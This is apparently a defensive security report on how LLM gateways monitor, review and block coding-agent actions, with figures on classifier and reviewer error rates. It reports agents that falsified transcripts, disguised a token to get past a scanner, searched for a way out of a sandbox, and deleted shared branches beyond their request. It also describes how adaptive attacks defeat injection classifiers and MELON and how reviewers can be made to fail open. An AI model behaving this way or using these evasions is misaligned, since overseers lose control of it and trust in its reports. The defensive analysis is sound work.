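Pinning means choosing an exact version and keeping it until someone decides to change it. For Docker images, it is safest to specify the image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents, because a tag such as "latest" can later point to a different image. A company that had pinned its gateway to an earlier digest would have avoided the October malware.

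A pinned gateway can fall behind on security fixes, but the dates suggest that a short delay before each upgrade can limit both risks. Both sets of malicious packages were gone within about three hours, on the longer estimate for March. Attackers took up to 36 hours to exploit the database injection flaw after its disclosure, and the fix was already out by then. A company that waited one day before installing each release would have avoided both sets of malicious packages and still patched the flaw in time. This is a small sample, and the quick discovery in March was partly luck, so the one-day wait should include a check of security firms' reports.

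LiteLLM also plans to give organisations fixes for the worst flaws through a private registry before it publishes them, because attackers can now use AI agents to work out a flaw from its patch. Customers on its existing private enterprise release were not affected in October.

#### Key rotation

Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. The master key that LiteLLM leaked in May would have been useless by October if the team had changed it every month. Rotation also invalidates keys that everyone assumes someone else has revoked.

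It does little against a thief who acts within hours, as in October, so the company also needs to be able to replace every provider key quickly. A rehearsal would reveal which production services fail when a key changes. As Aqua Security's experience shows, the company should cut off the intruder's access before creating new keys, because an intruder who still has access can copy those too. It should then create the new keys from a clean machine. The company also has to replace passwords and tokens that agents have sent through the gateway, and finding them may take longer than replacing the provider keys.

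#### Checks from outside the gateway

LiteLLM's administration page doesn't show callbacks loaded from the configuration file, so an administrator checking the page could miss the one that Obsidian installed. Another machine should regularly compare the gateway's program files and configuration with approved copies.

An accident in July suggests that a change at a gateway can last for days without such checks. LiteLLM reports that versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 rearranged part of Claude Code's requests on one route to Amazon's cloud. The answers were still correct, but the changed requests no longer matched the provider's cache. Among customers who reported the problem, the cache hit rate fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. The fix came six days after the problem began. An attacker who altered one response in a thousand wouldn't have caused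 such a visible rise in spending.

The company should also copy each entry in the gateway's log, as it is written, to storage where the gateway can add records but not change or delete them. An intruder who takes over the gateway then can't erase the copies of earlier entries, which may show how they got in.

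## What a gateway can and cannot observe

Even a trustworthy, well-maintained gateway can log only what it receives. Relying on its logs to monitor an agent also assumes that all the agent's model traffic passes through the gateway and that this traffic shows what the agent does.

Both premises depend on *complete mediation*, one of eight principles of secure design in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." It applies to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

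A gateway can check an agent's access to models if the requests reach it, but not its access to files, programs or databases, which the agent uses directly. It may block a command on its way to the laptop, but once the command runs, the gateway can't control what it opens or deletes. Complete mediation, which means checking every access, is therefore realistic for model use but not for the agent's actions. Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings rather than absolute rules, and a company that knows where the gaps are can cover some of them by other means.

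### Traffic that misses the gateway

Some agents never run on a company machine. Claude Code's cloud sessions and Slack integration run on Anthropic's servers and always use Anthropic's API, according to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway*. The company's network rules don't apply to them. Anthropic's *Roll out an LLM gateway for your organization* says no managed setting turns off cloud sessions and refers administrators to the controls in Anthropic's admin console. If Maya gave the auth.ts task to a cloud session, the gateway's log would contain nothing about it.

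An editor may let a company route only some of its features through a gateway. Cursor accepts a custom endpoint for chat but not for Tab, its autocomplete feature, which uses a built-in model, according to a setup guide from Modular, a company that hosts models. Cursor's own Composer models don't support custom endpoints either, according to a 2026 reply in the Cursor forum thread *First Calss support for Openrouter (BYOK feature for Premium Members)*. They return an error while a custom key is active, and the suggested workaround is to switch the key off, which also takes the developer off the gateway. Shah and colleagues list Cursor among the tools that Databricks' gateway supports and promise governance of "all your tokens, regardless of where they flow". If the forum reply is right, that promise doesn't seem to cover Tab or Composer.

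The Cursor requests that do reach a gateway come from Cursor's servers, not from the laptop. LiteLLM therefore tells users that the gateway must be reachable from the internet, so a company that wants to support Cursor can't restrict its gateway to its own network. The responses also pass through Cursor's servers, so the gateway's log doesn't prove what the editor received.

A gateway can log some requests made through personal accounts. If Maya's copy of Claude Code has the gateway's address but no gateway key, a saved personal login stays active, according to Anthropic. Her requests still pass through the gateway, which can log them, but they are billed to her own subscription. If the agent has neither the address nor the key, her requests go straight to the provider.

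A gateway cannot observe an agent's requests to a model running on the same laptop, because they never cross the network. These requests don't appear on the provider's bill either. Programs such as Ollama make a local model available at an address on the machine, and an agent that accepts custom endpoints can use it. Small models may also be more likely to obey hidden instructions, so these unobserved agents could be among the easiest to hijack.

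### Managed settings and network rules

The managed setting `allowedProviders` ties Claude Code to a gateway and blocks even a proxy that the developer runs herself. It requires version 2.1.285 or later, so the company also has to control which version people use. The setting works only in programs that read its file. Anthropic notes that the desktop app takes its gateway address from a separate configuration, that build servers need their own variables, and that Claude Code in a Linux environment on Windows reads the Windows settings only if another option is enabled. Maya could have three copies of Claude Code on one laptop with only one tied to the gateway. Another vendor's agent would not read the file.

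A network rule applies whichever program is running. The company lets only the gateway connect to model providers. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *fail-safe defaults* supports enforcing this with a list of permitted destinations rather than forbidden ones. No list of forbidden destinations would include every commodity router, and a mistake in one lets traffic through and may go unnoticed. If the list of permitted destinations is wrong, it blocks something legitimate and somebody complains. A short list of permitted destinations is practical on a build server, but on a laptop it soon grows long because the developer also has to read documentation and download packages.

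Strict rules also have side effects, because Claude Code makes some requests outside the gateway, such as version checks and telemetry. Anthropic's setting for turning off this traffic also stops automatic updates, so a company that uses it has to deliver security fixes another way. The agent's web-fetching tool also uses Anthropic's API to check whether a domain is safe. If a company blocks that API's address, it has to turn the safety check off, but allowing the address reopens a direct route to the models.

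Network rules also apply only within the network, so they don't cover a developer's own computer at home and can't prevent the use of a local model.

A company can estimate how much agent activity its gateway misses by comparing session counts from two sources. Claude Code can send telemetry, a record of its own activity, to a server the company chooses, and both the telemetry and the gateway requests identify the session. If telemetry shows 1,000 sessions in a month and the gateway shows 940, the other 60 either sent their requests elsewhere or made none. Cloud sessions can also send telemetry if the company configures it for them. The comparison leaves out any agent that sends no telemetry, so matching counts don't prove that the second premise holds.

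### What the gateway sees of each event

If every request passes through the gateway, the gateway receives each tool call before the agent program runs it, and later receives the result that the program reports. It does not observe the execution itself, which happens on the laptop.

| Event | What the gateway sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a file | The path, then the contents in the next request | Very little |
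| A shell command | The command, then its reported output | The files it changed and the connections it opened |
| A script fetched and run | The script's address and whatever it printed | The script's text, unless the agent displayed it |
| A dependency's install step | The install command and the installer's summary | The code that each package ran during installation |
| A tool run by the provider, such as web search | Usually the call and its result together | Any chance to stop the call before it ran |
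| The last command of a session | The command | The result, if the session ends before another request |
| Hidden or encrypted reasoning | At most a summary and an encrypted record | The full reasoning |

When Maya's agent ran the contributor's refresh script, the gateway would have received only the command and a harmless line of output. The script went directly from the contributor's server to her laptop.

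The first row of the table is the best case for the company, because a complete log contains everything the model read during the task. The log is much weaker evidence of what the model's commands did.

A reported result can also be false, as when OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts. Claude Code can add a header with each tool call's run time, which could reveal that a test suite took two minutes instead of the usual three seconds. But the agent program that reports the results also measures the time, and Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* explains that the header arrives only with the next request in the same conversation. If Maya closes the agent while a command is running, the gateway may never receive a record of how long it took or whether it finished.

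### Joining requests into sessions

A busy gateway receives requests from hundreds of agents at once. To follow what one agent did, an investigator has to pick out its requests and put them in order. When each request repeats the whole conversation, the investigator can do this by matching the overlapping text. That overlap disappears in WebSocket mode and after the agent program shortens a long conversation. A company that saves space by storing only the last request of each session may therefore lose the early commands.

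Claude Code makes the job easier by labelling its requests. Each request has a session identifier. A subagent's requests also include its own identifier and, if another subagent started it, that parent's identifier. Optional headers show which user prompt a request serves and whether it belongs to the main conversation, a subagent or a side job such as writing a session title. Anthropic leaves these headers off by default for gateways because some proxies reject requests with unrecognised headers.

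A session may not match a single task, because Maya can do three unrelated jobs in one session, or clear the conversation halfway through a job and get a new session identifier. The agent program supplies these identifiers, so a thief who uses her gateway key with his own software can omit or invent them. The gateway can verify the key but cannot verify the session identifier, so it falls short of the foolproof identification that complete mediation requires.

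Joining requests matters because a harmful sequence can consist of calls that look harmless one at a time. Suppose an agent does the following:

1. It reads a settings file that contains a database password.
2. It writes a debugging report that includes the current settings.
3. It commits the report and pushes the branch to a repository.

Agents make each of these three calls every day. Together, the calls are merely careless if the repository is private, but they publish the password if it is public. The push command names the repository but doesn't show who can read it, so even an investigator with the whole session has to find that out from a source outside the gateway.

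The steps can also be spread across subagents or sessions. If one subagent reads the settings and another writes the report, their shared session identifier connects the two steps. If one session plants a script on Monday and another runs it on Thursday, the session identifiers differ, but a security team can still connect the steps by project. Claude Code's telemetry can tag each event with its repository, so the team can look at everything agents did to one project, across sessions and developers. Wider searches include more innocent activity, and the number of possible combinations of events grows quickly.

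### Which record answers which question

Other systems record what the gateway misses. On the laptop, the useful sources are the agent's telemetry and the security software that records which programs start and what they do.

| Record | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | What did the model read, and what did it ask for? | Nothing about execution |
| Agent telemetry | Which calls did the agent program run, and who or what approved them? | It reports a command but not everything the command started |
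| Endpoint security log | Which programs ran, and which files did they open? | It may not show why |
| Network log | Where did data go, and how much? | Encryption hides the contents |
| Repository log | What changed or was copied, and with whose credential? | It may not distinguish Maya from her agent |

In the refresh-script attack, the gateway log would contain the planted comment and the command. Telemetry would show that the agent ran the command without asking anyone. The endpoint log could show the script opening the file with the repository token, and the network log would show a connection to the contributor's server. If the contributor later used the token, the repository log would show a download from an unfamiliar address. An investigator with only the gateway log would know how the attack started but not that it had succeeded.

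Shared identifiers make it practical to combine gateway logs with Claude Code's telemetry. Anthropic says that with detailed logging on, the telemetry includes the full text of each shell command and the identifier of each successful commit. Recent versions also include the identifier of the model response that contained the tool call. Someone who finds a back door in the login code can trace the commit to the tool call that made it, then use the response identifier to find the request in the gateway log, if the gateway stored that identifier. That request contains the text the model read just before it made the tool call. Claude Code only emits the events, so the company needs other software to connect them and raise alerts.

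When the agent uses an API key instead of a Claude account, its telemetry events identify only the installation and the session, unless the company adds the developer's name.

Someone who controls Maya's laptop can probably stop its telemetry but can't delete the gateway's log. An intruder at the gateway can alter that log but not the laptop's. Administrators can use managed settings to set which server receives telemetry, but Anthropic's *Monitoring* warns that a developer can still switch off a whole category of telemetry unless the administrator also locks the setting that selects it.

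Saltzer and Schroeder discuss whether reliably recording a break-in can substitute for preventing one. They compare this approach to putting a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get the papers, but the next user will see the damage. They write that computer systems rarely relied on this approach because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record. Sending each record to a separate system makes erasing it much harder.

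### The log as a risk

A full gateway log may be the largest collection of a company's secrets. Cloudflare says coding agents routinely send source code and configuration files, which can include keys and customer data. The log also contains what employees typed, which may include complaints about a colleague or questions about their own health.

The log is harder to clean when an agent resends the whole conversation with each request. If the agent reads a password before its third request, a task of 50 requests leaves 48 copies of the password in the log, and deleting the entry where someone noticed it removes only one.

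A company that runs a gateway has to decide how much text to record, how long to keep it and who may read it, unless the gateway is a sealed relay, which gives its operator no text to store.

#### How much to record

A company can record tool calls without recording conversations, which gives it more than the metadata needed for billing but less than the full text an investigator needs. Claude Code's telemetry allows this because it has separate settings for recording prompts, responses and tool details, all off by default. The recorded commands can still contain passwords, though. Turning on prompt recording also turns on response recording, unless the administrator sets response recording separately.

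#### Redaction

A gateway can remove secrets from a request before forwarding it, or only from the stored copy. Changing the request can make it fail, because Anthropic's API checks that earlier messages still match the ones that produced the model's reasoning. Forwarding the request unchanged and redacting only the stored copy avoids this risk, but the provider still receives the secrets.

Redaction rules are easy to get wrong. Claude Code's telemetry puts the text of a prompt in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`, so a rule that covers only one leaves a readable copy in the other. Anthropic also warns that in Cowork, its agent for general office work, an error message can repeat part of the request that caused it, regardless of the content settings.

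Redacting secrets from a log makes it less useful after a theft, when the company needs to know which passwords to change. The gateway could instead replace each secret with a keyed fingerprint, a meaningless string that is always the same for the same secret. An investigator could then find every session that contained a stolen password without the log revealing the password.

#### Retention

Keeping records for only a short time limits what a thief can take, but investigations often need old records. If a thief first uses a leaked key four months after the leak, a company that keeps records for 90 days can't examine the day of the leak. Since metadata is much less sensitive than text, one reasonable compromise is to keep metadata and tool calls for a year and full text for a month, and to keep records of sessions under investigation longer.

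In addition to the central log, Claude Code keeps session data on the laptop, and a managed setting controls how long it stays there. The cleanup runs only when someone starts the program, so an unused laptop keeps its data until then. Some files stay until someone deletes them manually.

#### Access

Coralogix, which sells a service for storing such records, advises companies to send detailed logs only to systems with suitable access controls and retention policies. The people who run the gateway need its metadata every day but rarely need to read conversations. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *separation of privilege*, a company could encrypt the conversations so that reading them requires two people, such as a security investigator and someone from the legal department. This would prevent a curious manager, or someone with a single stolen password, from reading them alone.

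#### Privacy and investigation

The two-person rule also affects the hardest conflict, between developers' privacy and the needs of an investigation. A security team would like to keep every session unredacted for years because it can't know in advance which one will matter. Developers have good reason to object to a permanent record of their working conversations, and employment or data protection law may limit what the company can keep. If developers believe managers read the log, some will probably move to personal accounts or local models, so heavier monitoring could reduce how much the company sees of what its agents do.

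If a company deletes text after a month and a security firm reveals a poisoned README three months after agents read it, the company can still find out which agents ran the suspicious command, but not which ones read the file and did nothing. It could keep a fingerprint of every file an agent reads and compare these fingerprints with that of the poisoned version. This would find only exact copies, so an attacker could evade it by changing a few words in each copy.

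## Detecting and stopping harmful actions at the gateway

A security team can search its log for a poisoned README to explain damage that has already happened, but the argument for a gateway is that it can also stop misuse. To do so, the gateway needs a check that can distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones (the fourth premise) in time to block the harmful ones (the fifth).

A gateway can do *monitoring*, which means recording traffic and alerting someone when part of it looks wrong, or *enforcement*, which means refusing to pass that part on. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, used gateways only for monitoring. Each test agent had its own gateway, which copied every request and response to a program that the agent couldn't tamper with. Han could tell from the copies whether an attack failed because the model refused or because the agent program blocked a command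 the model had already written. A company that counts only successful attacks may not notice when one of these two defences has stopped working.

Cloudflare's filter for sensitive data either flags a match or blocks it, depending on how the customer configures it.

### Methods of detection

#### Fixed rules on tool calls

A fixed rule compares the name and arguments of each tool call with a list. A company might block any command that downloads from an unlisted site, destroys cloud infrastructure or pushes code to an outside repository. Rules are fast and predictable, and persuasive text has no effect on them, but they catch only the commands that somebody thought of in advance.

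An agent can get past a rule, deliberately or not, by doing the same thing another way. A rule against the shell's delete command misses a short Python program that deletes the same files. Rules loose enough for daily work often permit nearly anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that began with the word "python".

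Researchers have built stricter rule systems that limit an agent to the actions its task needs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to attack such systems with full knowledge of their rules. As of June 2026, the paper described whether they would withstand a strong attacker as an open question.

#### Filters for secrets

A secret filter searches the text of requests for strings that look like keys, or for exact copies of passwords the company has registered. It works best on accidental leaks. If Maya's agent opens a settings file that contains a database password, the filter can catch the password in the next request before it reaches the provider.

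A filter that blocks a request containing a password ends up stopping the session, because later requests usually repeat the password. A filter that only flags such requests will raise an alert on each one unless it recognises repeats.

The filter is much less effective against theft, because stolen secrets usually leave by a route other than the gateway. For example, the repository token that the refresh script stole from Maya never passed through the gateway.

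A filter can also miss a secret that passes through it in altered form. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that a scanner had blocked for using an authentication token. The model split the token into two pieces, obscured them, and wrote code that rebuilt the token when it ran. No outsider was involved, and the model's comments to the user gave getting around the scanner as the reason.

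#### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier estimates whether the files, web pages and command output in a request contain instructions planted for a model. It is usually a small model trained on examples. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) calls it the easiest defence to deploy, since neither the agent nor the main model has to change. A classifier at the gateway could have flagged the comment in Maya's test file before her agent's model read it.

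Published accuracy scores are a poor guide to how well a classifier would detect harmful actions at the gateway. According to *Passing the Test You Trained On*, developers test classifiers on benchmark text that differs from what agents read, and they don't check whether the benchmark overlaps with the training data. In a controlled comparison, where a classifier worked depended on the form of its training text, not on whether it had seen the same attack wording before. A classifier trained on short chat prompts may therefore do badly on a long test log.

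False alarms are also common. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested classifiers on pairs of web pages, one with an injection and one without. The best general-purpose model, prompted to act as a detector, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of the harmless pages. A small model trained on the pairs wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40%. Even at 1.35%, an agent that reads 50 harmless pages has a 49% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The rates may differ for code, but code is full of legitimate instructions, and 97% of the alarms in Nakibly and Babo's GitHub census were false.

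#### Review by a second model

A second model can read the conversation and judge whether the user would want the proposed action. This catches unwanted actions that no rule can express. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent began deleting them from the shared server as well, although the user may have meant only the local copies. The delete command was ordinary and was excessive only because the request was vague.

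Anthropic and OpenAI give their reviewers different information. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's own comments, so text planted in a file can't reach it directly and the agent can't argue for its own actions. But the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer for Codex that receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and can run read-only checks. That reviewer has more facts but is exposed to more hostile text. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands.

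Both designs fail when the conversation doesn't contain the fact needed to judge an action, such as which database a string of letters refers to. They also fail if an intruder at the gateway forges the verdict.

#### Comparison with usual behaviour

Anomaly detection flags activity that is unusual for a user, based mostly on metadata such as times, network addresses, request volumes and the kinds of tool an agent calls. It can catch a stolen key used from a new address, or an agent that starts opening credential files in projects its user has never worked on. Like a spending alert, it can miss a patient thief who stays within the user's normal range, and it raises false alarms when legitimate work is unusual.

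The evidence on this method is thin. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), a behaviour monitor flagged any source that made 60 or more requests a minute. The test program sent about 250 a second, so the monitor flagged it constantly and produced many false positives. This result is weak evidence of how the method would perform in an office, but it shows how much depends on the threshold. At the 28 seconds per step that Zhu and colleagues measured, a developer running 28 agents at once would also reach 60 requests a minute.

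### Filters against attackers who adapt

Testing a filter against a fixed list of attacks overstates how well it works, because a real attacker can keep changing the wording until an attack gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences this way, including four injection classifiers. Their program submitted a malicious text, received the classifier's verdict and confidence score, had a language model suggest changes, and tried again.

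The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against classifiers from Protect AI, Meta (PromptGuard) and Google (Model Armor), and 71% of the time against PIGuard. *Passing the Test You Trained On* notes that a comparison of nine such tools, published the same year, had found PIGuard effective against injections in external content.

Many of the winning texts didn't look like attacks. One claimed that company policy required the agent to delete a tracking file after each calendar change. A classifier sensitive enough to flag that text would also flag many genuine instructions. Combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem either.

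Nasr and colleagues also beat MELON, a more sophisticated check that runs the model a second time on the same tool outputs but asks only for a summary. If both runs produce the same tool calls, MELON attributes the calls to text in those outputs rather than to the user's request. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. An attacker who knew about the summary task could add a line telling the model to ignore the planted instructions whenever it was asked to summarise.

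These figures probably overstate the danger to a company today, because each success also required the main model to obey, and current models obey less often than those of 2025. The attackers also received a score after every attempt, which an outsider attacking a private gateway normally wouldn't. But anyone can practise on their own copy of a publicly available classifier.

A classifier built for code has the same weakness. *CodeSentinel* (2026) reports a detection score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.74 when the attacker added 20 odd-looking but harmless pieces of code as decoys, and to 0.66 under an attack that apparently made the injection blend in.

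*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for relying on things an attacker can't easily change, such as the source of a text. Han found that models recognised malicious content much more often when the agent program labelled untrusted text by its source. A gateway could add these labels, but altering requests can break the agent's features, so it is better for the agent program to add them.

Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. That seems right for GitHub, where about a quarter of the 43 attacks in the census were copies of a single issue. A company should use the classifier to remove such simple attacks and assume that a determined attacker will get past it.

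### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. *Precision* is the share of flagged calls that really are harmful. Let *p* be the share of all calls that are harmful, *r* the detector's recall (the share of harmful calls it flags) and *f* its false positive rate. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, roughly what a thousand agents would make in eight hours at 28 seconds per step, and ten of those calls are harmful. A detector with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 0.4% flags eight of the ten, along with about 4,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 0.2%, or one real case in about 500 alerts. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs 42 full-time analysts to review each day's alerts.

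Better recall hardly helps, because a detector that caught all ten would still have a precision of about 0.25%. The company has to either lower the false positive rate or skip judging calls that can't do much harm, which raises *p* among the calls it judges.

#### Grouping alerts by session

An analyst can review a whole session at once instead of each call. If the million calls come from 20,000 sessions of 50 calls each and the false alarms are scattered at random, about 3,630 sessions contain at least one false alarm, so reviewing by session saves less than a tenth of the work. It saves much more if the false alarms cluster, for example because one project's deployment script sets off the same rule 30 times.

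The company could instead require two alarms in a session before it alerts anyone. About 345 sessions would still trigger an alert from false alarms alone. This rule works well against an agent that keeps trying different ways around a barrier, but it would usually miss an attack that needs only one command, such as Maya's refresh script.

#### Adding a second stage

A fast filter can screen calls first, so that a slower, more careful reviewer examines only the ones it flags. Anthropic's auto mode works this way. Its first stage gives a one-word verdict, leans towards blocking, and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless calls. The second stage reasons about the flagged calls and reduces that rate to 0.4%.

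The 0.4% in the example is therefore the result of two stages. If a third stage worked as well as the second, it would leave about 190 false alarms and seven real ones. That estimate is optimistic, because another model reading the same text will tend to repeat the second stage's mistakes. A third stage is more likely to help if it uses a new fact, such as whether the repository the agent is pushing to is public.

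#### Making a false alarm cheap

At this error rate, monitoring would require 42 analysts, so it is better to have the detector block the call and let the agent try something else. Anthropic says that a wrong block in auto mode leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. At 28 seconds each, 4,000 retries a day would take 31 hours of agent time, or less than two minutes per agent across a thousand agents.

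Easy retries also help an agent attempting harmful actions. If a detector catches 80% of harmful calls and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three times has a 49% chance of getting at least one through. Both companies therefore limit the number of blocks. Claude Code stops and asks a person after three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three consecutive blocks or ten in the last fifty reviews.

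### Published error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error rates for AI reviewers they use on their own staff's coding agents. In both products, the agent program calls a model to review an action before running it, and neither reviewer is part of a gateway.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it doesn't review | Read-only tools and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox already permits |
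| Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks or data theft missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic thefts | 0.7% of synthetic injections |

The 17% is the most informative figure in the table because those 52 cases came from real sessions, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the branch's history.

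OpenAI's results depend heavily on the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside it. The reviewer judged the other 720 and denied seven, after which the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three. If all the harmful actions are among the 720, they are about 14 times as common there as in the full sample, which improves the reviewer's precision. A gateway that judged every call would not have that advantage.

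#### People as the alternative

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the reviewer with people in a coding study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through the session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Testers stopped only six commands that auto mode missed, and 110 got past both.

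The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so Maya would probably be more careful on her own laptop. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts in real work, which suggests she wouldn't stay careful for long.

#### Harder tests

Other tests show how much the miss rate depends on the cases. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved the reviewer. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test with a much higher miss rate, in which the tester varied how far an agent's actions could reach and how risky its environment was. Of 253 actions, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (20%). Some of the misses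 were actions that auto mode never sends to its reviewer, but the miss rate was still 70% among the actions it does send.

The second test used infrastructure tasks, where it is often unclear what the user has authorised. A model made the first judgement of each action. This is a single experiment, but it tests the weakness that Anthropic found in its own misses. A company whose agents mostly administer servers should expect worse results than those in the table.

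In a prompt-injection test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The reviewer accounts for little of this, because the average success rate without it was only 0.09%. A reviewer's effect is clearer with GPT-5.6 Sol, where 137 of the 720 attacks succeeded with full access and 42 with Auto-review. That is a large reduction, though well short of the 99.3% recall in OpenAI's own synthetic test. The attacks weren't adapted to either company's reviewer, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

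#### Monitoring whole sessions

OpenAI found that judging one action at a time wasn't enough for the model that disguised the token. That model also spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox to post its results to a public GitHub project, although it was instructed to post them only to Slack. OpenAI suspended access and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops and can pause the session.

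OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It gives no false positive rate, but says the first version is deliberately conservative and that it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions. It also reports no serious evasion in the weeks since it restored access. OpenAI published this claim on 20 July, the day it learned that other OpenAI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so the claim can apply only to the monitored deployment.

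#### What a gateway could do with the same methods

A gateway receives the user's messages and the tool calls, which is all the text that Anthropic's reviewer reads, so a company could run a similar reviewer there. But Claude Code now gives its reviewer the state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and checks whether the destination of a push is public. A gateway would have to get these facts from the laptop or the repository server.

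The advantage of a gateway is that developers can't switch it off. Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November, which should reduce that share. But developers can choose another mode unless an administrator prevents it, and other vendors' agents may have no reviewer. A reviewer at the gateway covers every agent whose traffic passes through it.

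### Holding a command until the verdict arrives

To enforce a verdict, the gateway has to hold back the tool call until the check finishes. If it relays each event of the response immediately, the agent receives the whole command as soon as the gateway does.

Cloudflare's method of holding back the full response also delays the text that the developer is waiting to read. A gateway could relay the explanatory text as it arrives and hold only the events that belong to a tool call. This should add little delay beyond the time the check takes, since an agent can't run a command until all of it has arrived.

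Checking a call against a fixed rule takes milliseconds, while having another model review it might take one second. A task of 50 calls at 28 seconds per step lasts about 23 minutes, so reviewing every call would add 50 seconds, or less than 4%. Auto mode saves time by sending only suspicious calls to its slower stage.

A gateway is less able than the agent program to handle what happens after a block. In auto mode, the model receives the reason for the refusal in place of the tool's result and can change its approach. If a gateway removes the command from a response or replaces it with a message, provider signatures would expose the change as tampering. If it withholds the whole response, the agent receives an error and may then stop working, or resend the same request and get the same command back. The claim that a false alarm leads only to a retry is therefore less certain at a gateway,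 and a company should test it with each agent it uses.

#### Blocking or alerting afterwards

Blocking is the only useful response to irreversible actions. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a script can upload a repository token in less than a second. An analyst who reads the alert ten minutes later can limit what the thief does next but can't get the token back.

Alerting afterwards is good enough when the company can reverse the action or when its effects build up slowly. If an agent commits vulnerable code to a branch that someone will review before release, an alert the next morning is soon enough. It is also soon enough for a thief who spends $10 a day, because one day's loss is small.

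A sensible policy is to block a short list of severe actions, such as sending data outside the company or deleting production resources, and record the rest. Anthropic takes this approach in auto mode, where the reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

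#### When the check itself fails

Sooner or later, the check will crash or take too long. A gateway that *fails open* then forwards the command unchecked so that developers can keep working, while one that *fails closed* withholds it to keep unchecked commands off their machines.

Suppose the check is unavailable for one call in a thousand. At a million calls a day, a gateway that fails open lets 1,000 unchecked commands through daily. If the failures are random and ten calls a day are harmful, about one harmful call gets through this way every 100 days, which is negligible next to the two that the detector misses every day.

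An attacker can deliberately cause the reviewer to fail. A reviewer that calls a model has a quota with the provider, and someone with a stolen gateway key might use up that quota with a burst of requests. Very long inputs might also make the reviewer time out. A gateway that fails open would then forward the harmful command without review.

If every call failed closed, a fault in the reviewer would stop every developer's agent. To avoid this, the company can use fixed rules, which run on the gateway itself and depend on no outside service, to decide which calls may proceed without a verdict. During an outage, the gateway could forward file reads and withhold commands that contact outside servers or change production systems. Codex reports a timeout to the agent separately from a denial, with a note that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. This should make the agent less likely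 to abandon a legitimate task.

### Responding to an alert

Since most alerts are false, the first response should be easy to undo, such as pausing the session. Replacing 20 passwords after each of 4,000 alerts could do more damage than most attacks. When the monitor for OpenAI's long-running model pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can resume the work after checking what happened.

If the alert turns out to be real, the security team has four jobs:

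1. Revoke the gateway key, so that the agent gets no further instructions from the model. If each session has its own token, Maya's other work can continue.
2. Stop the session on the machine itself. Revoking the key doesn't end a command that is already running, such as a script that is still uploading files. Someone has to stop the agent and everything it started, or disconnect the machine from the network. They should copy the evidence before deleting anything.
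3. Rotate every credential that the session could reach, starting with those that give the most access. The gateway's log doesn't show which files a script opened, so the team can't limit this to the credentials it knows the agent used.
4. Find the cause and check who else has met it. If a poisoned comment started the attack, the next agent to read that file may do the same thing.

On Maya's laptop, the third job could cover her repository token and cloud keys, the project's database password, and the saved login that renews her other tokens. If her agent had run in a container with only a token for one repository, the team would have one credential to replace.

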